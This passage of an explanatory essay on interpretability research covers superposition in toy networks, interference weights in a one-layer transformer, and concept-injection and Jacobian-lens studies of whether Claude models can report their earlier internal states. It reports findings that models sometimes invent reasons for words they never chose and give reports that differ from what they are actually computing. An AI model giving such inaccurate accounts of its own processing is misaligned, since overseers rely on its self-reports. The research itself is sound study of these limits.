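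*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traces this advantage to the skip connection. The features had random directions that were only nearly perpendicular, so the skip connection mixed a little of each feature into the outputs for the others. The neurons could lower the error by correcting this mixing, which is a separate task from computing max(0, x). The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

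Removing the mixing doesn't by itself make the network share its neurons between features. When the loss squares each error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1, so a network can do well while ignoring half of the features. When the loss uses fourth powers instead, one error of 1 adds as much as 10,000 errors of 0.1. A network trained with fourth powers and no skip connection handles all 100 features about equally well, and each feature activates 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, which does count as computation in superposition.

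Training can produce this sharing, but whether it does depends on which errors the loss penalizes. A language model's loss rises steeply when the model gives the correct token a very low probability, which may favor sharing too. Results from the toy model aren't enough to tell, because its task has only one step and its features are independent.

### Connections nobody trained for

When features share a stream, the connections between them share it too. A virtual weight is the direct connection between a write and a later read, and one exists for every pair of features, whether or not it is useful. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) counted these weights in a one-layer transformer with no normalisation and a 256-dimensional stream. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP with a larger set of more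 interpretable features, and computed every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The model's 2.9 million parameters produced about 331 million virtual weights.

Training can't set 331 million weights independently when they all depend on 2.9 million numbers. A useful connection between one pair therefore also creates accidental connections between others. Turner and colleagues found an example in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes it worse.

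The model still gets the word right by adding up several flawed contributions. The direct path from the current token favors " Mrs", the attention path favors "ely" and the MLP path favors "ATION". Each path also gives "E" a fairly high score, and "E" has the highest total. The errors differ from path to path, so they add up less than the correct signal does.

To find out how common such accidents are, Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. They removed the least effective weights and measured the loss on new text. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which means the model gave the correct token about 1% less probability. Removing 85% raised it by a little under 0.1 nats. When they kept only 1% of the weights, about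 as many as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse.

Effectiveness only partly separates useful weights from accidental ones. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Helpfulness takes a lot of computation to measure, so the team estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights. About 48% helped on average, 13% had no effect, and the remaining 39% or so did harm. But in total, the helpful weights in the sample lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it, and 2.4% of the weights provided 90% of the help.

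### Does interference carry information?

The one-layer study gives little support to janus's suggestion, in *There are two distinct information highways in the transformer architecture*, that interference between copies of earlier states encodes how those states differ. If many weak connections together carried subtle information, removing 70% of all connections should have increased the loss by more than 0.01 nats. But the remaining 30% are still about 99 million connections, 34 times the number of parameters in the model. Useful computation in this model is therefore spread widely over shared connections, even though most connections contribute almost nothing.

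This is only an indirect test. Turner and colleagues define an interference weight as one that is irrelevant or harmful, so in their sense interference can't be useful. Janus, however, uses the word for the meeting of states that have travelled through different layers and positions. A one-layer model has hardly any such meetings, so the result can't rule out that deeper models use them.

The evidence is better for a weaker version of the idea. In the word networks that Prieto and colleagues trained, interference from "December" made the reading for "Christmas" more accurate. But this interference reflected which words usually occur together in the training text, not how the network's own state had changed.

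## Whether models can report on their own earlier states

A model can use an early result to choose its next word without being able to report that result. Janus's essay concludes only that the architecture lets a model access information about its own processing at earlier tokens, and leaves open how models use this access in practice.

On the opposing view, a model asked why it gave an answer only rereads the transcript and works out a plausible reason from it, as an outsider could. This fits Birch's view that little besides the transcript links one prediction step to the next, though Beckmann and Butlin disagree with him.

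Suppose a model has to think of a sport, copy out an unrelated sentence, and then name the sport. If it answers "soccer", it may have stored this choice before copying the sentence, or chosen only when it had to answer. The text is the same in both cases, and observing the model can't show which happened, because the text and the weights determine every state in the cache, so the model could have computed its answer afresh from the text. A researcher therefore has to change an earlier state without changing the text. If the answer changes to match, it depended on that state.

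### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) changed the internal states of several Claude models in this way. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the residual stream just before the model's answer to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average recording for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one, while adding a multiple of the vector to the stream at one layer.

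A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best layer, about two thirds of the way up, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the production models made no false claims in 100 trials. (With a true false-alarm rate of 3%, a run of 100 trials without any false alarm would have a probability of about 5%.)

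The injected vectors did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", which is evidence against a general bias toward "yes". The vector might instead make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought could be a way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors produced detections only when they were about four times as strong as the usual injections, and then in only 9% of 100 trials.

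The result depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injection.

This experiment is weaker evidence about earlier states than about internal states in general. The injection continued throughout the model's response, so the model could have detected the vector at the positions where it was answering, without using its states at earlier positions.

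### Changing only the earlier positions

Two of Lindsey's other experiments avoid this problem. In one, Lindsey injected a concept only at the positions of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The models could not have found the injected word by rereading the sentence. Lindsey does not find this result particularly surprising, since attention heads routinely fetch information from earlier positions. It is more interesting that the instruction determines whether the model retrieves the text or the injected concept.

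In the other experiment, Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer such as "bread" on the model's behalf. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the model's states before the filled-in answer, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the same vector after the answer, while the model processed the follow-up question, had no similar effect.

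The transcript up to the follow-up question is identical with and without the injection, so a model that only reread its text would respond the same way in both cases. The difference in Opus 4.1's responses is good evidence that it consults earlier states, but weaker evidence that it remembers an intention. The injected vector may just make the context seem to be about bread, so that the word seems to fit. Lindsey suggests that attention heads compare the word with what the earlier states predicted, which would not require a general ability to examine past thoughts.

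The experiment also shows that a report can depend on an earlier state and still be wrong. The model never chose "bread", but it treated an externally added vector as its own plan.

### Noticing without identifying

The large open models in Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) could detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept. A mechanism that only registers unusual states would produce this pattern. Suppose a neuron measures the stream's value along some direction, which normally stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and an injection raises it to 4. The neuron can signal that the value is unusual, but if many neurons like this feed into one general signal, that signal doesn't indicate which direction caused it.

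Lindsey proposes a detector of this kind as one possible explanation, but notes that it can't be that simple, because what counts as usual depends on the prompt. The detector must also have developed for some other purpose, since nobody injects concepts during training.

Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how open-weight models detect injected concepts. The models detected them at modest rates, with no false positives across different prompts and dialogue formats. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, could not do this. The ability appeared during post-training, when developers turn a base model into an assistant, and came from methods that train on contrasts between preferred and rejected answers. The base models Lindsey tested also failed, because they often reported injected concepts when there were none.

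A base model and the assistant made from it have the same architecture, and both can read earlier states through the cache. So their different results support janus's distinction between what the architecture allows and what a model does with it.

### The Jacobian lens

None of this shows which part of the stream a report draws on. To find out, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a readout called the Jacobian lens. The logit lens applies the model's output readout directly to an intermediate state $h_l$. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the state by a matrix $J_l$:

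$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

The derivative measures how a small change in the stream at layer $l$ and position $t$ would change the final stream at position $t'$, which is either $t$ or a later position. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and 1,000 texts. The lens then lists the words that a state would, on average, make the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

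The averaging separates what a direction stands for from what the model does with it in particular texts. Suppose moving the stream along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in every text. In the 10 of the 1,000 texts that contain a question about legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 3. The average effect is 0.5 for "spider" but only 0.03 for "eight", so the lens maps the direction to "spider".

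The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction, so it has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to name. There are more tokens than dimensions, so nearly any state is some combination of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only the part of a state that a few directions, usually at most 25, can represent together with positive weights. They call this part the J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it accounted for no more than 10% of the stream's variance. In roughly the first 38% of the model's depth, the lens's readouts were mostly uninterpretable, so either the model holds nothing there that it could put into words, or the lens can't read it. From there to about 92% of the depth, the lens showed more abstract content, such as intermediate results. In the last few layers, it mostly showed the token the model was about to produce.

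### A failed replication on GPT-2

In an independent test, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on small models. The tester checked how highly each lens ranked the token to which the model gave the highest probability. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested, and in the early layers its median rank for that token was in the thousands. On GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers.

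Gurnee and colleagues had already reported a similar result for Claude. The Jacobian lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network. They regard this as an advantage because they want the lens to show intermediate results instead of the output. On six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known concept without saying it, the Jacobian lens found the concept more reliably than the logit lens did. The GPT-2 test didn't include such prompts, so its main result doesn't contradict theirs.

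The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens one to five places ahead, a result that is harder to dismiss because the lens is supposed to capture what a model might say later. Too little data probably does not explain this. The tester used at most 150 texts instead of 1,000, but on Sonnet 4.5 as few as 10 were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other lenses. The Jacobian lens may work poorly on small models, or the logit lens may work unusually well on GPT-2. *JLence*, a separate reimplementation, applies the method to Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, where a comparison on unspoken concepts would be more informative.

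For Claude, the evidence includes interventions as well as readouts. When Sonnet 4.5 had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 prompts.

### What reports draw on

Gurnee and colleagues also asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They replaced the chosen item with another in the model's internal states and checked whether the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In some trials they swapped the lens directions. In others they used ordinary concept vectors like Lindsey's, which they split into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. All the changes were the same size.

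| What they swapped | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| lens directions | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Part of this result follows from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. But the method did not guarantee that the remainder would have so little effect, since it made up about 93% of the variance of a typical concept vector. That small effect disappeared when the researchers kept the J-space part from changing in response. A linear probe could therefore easily find a concept in a part of the stream that has almost no influence on what the model reports.

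These swaps covered every position, including the one where the model answered, but another experiment changed only the user's turn. When Gurnee and colleagues started the model's answer with a claim to have detected an injected thought, its most likely guess at the thought was "elephant". (In Lindsey's control trials, "apple" and "elephant" were the most common false reports from a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals.) The Jacobian lens already showed "elephant" at a comma in the user's question. When the researchers injected the direction for "lightning" into the user's turn, the model named lightning instead, and in most trials with other words it also named the injected concept. A guess that looks random can therefore come from an earlier internal state.

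The model's reports of injected concepts depend on particular attention heads. About 1% of the heads in the middle layers copy J-space content to later positions especially well. Switching these heads off lowered the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not lower it. In ordinary text, switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop in reporting.

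These reports can't come from rereading, because the injected word isn't in the text. But they don't refute Lederman and Mahowald's finding, because Gurnee and colleagues studied different models and injected directions chosen for their effect on particular words, which should make the concepts easier to name. As *J-Space* points out, the results neither demonstrate nor rule out subjective experience.

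### Results that a model uses but doesn't report

A model's report can also differ from what it is doing. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space at the positions of the question. The model answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The same happened across eight passages. A model that answered by rereading the passage would have said "Spanish", so the answer must have come from the altered states. The continuation could still draw on the states at the passage's positions, which the swap did not change.

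A model sometimes seems to put a result into a reportable form only when a question requires it. In another experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When a question before the passage asked for the next word, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens readouts. When the question asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage, and the model answered with it. The model needed the same grammatical information to answer both questions.

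A question that comes after the passage can't have this effect, because earlier positions can't attend to later ones. The model would have to derive the label from what it had stored or work it out again from the words. Either could give the right answer, so a correct answer to a question about earlier processing is poor evidence that the model used stored results from it. To tell the two apart, a researcher could change the grammatical information at the passage's positions after the model has processed the passage, and see whether the later answer changes.
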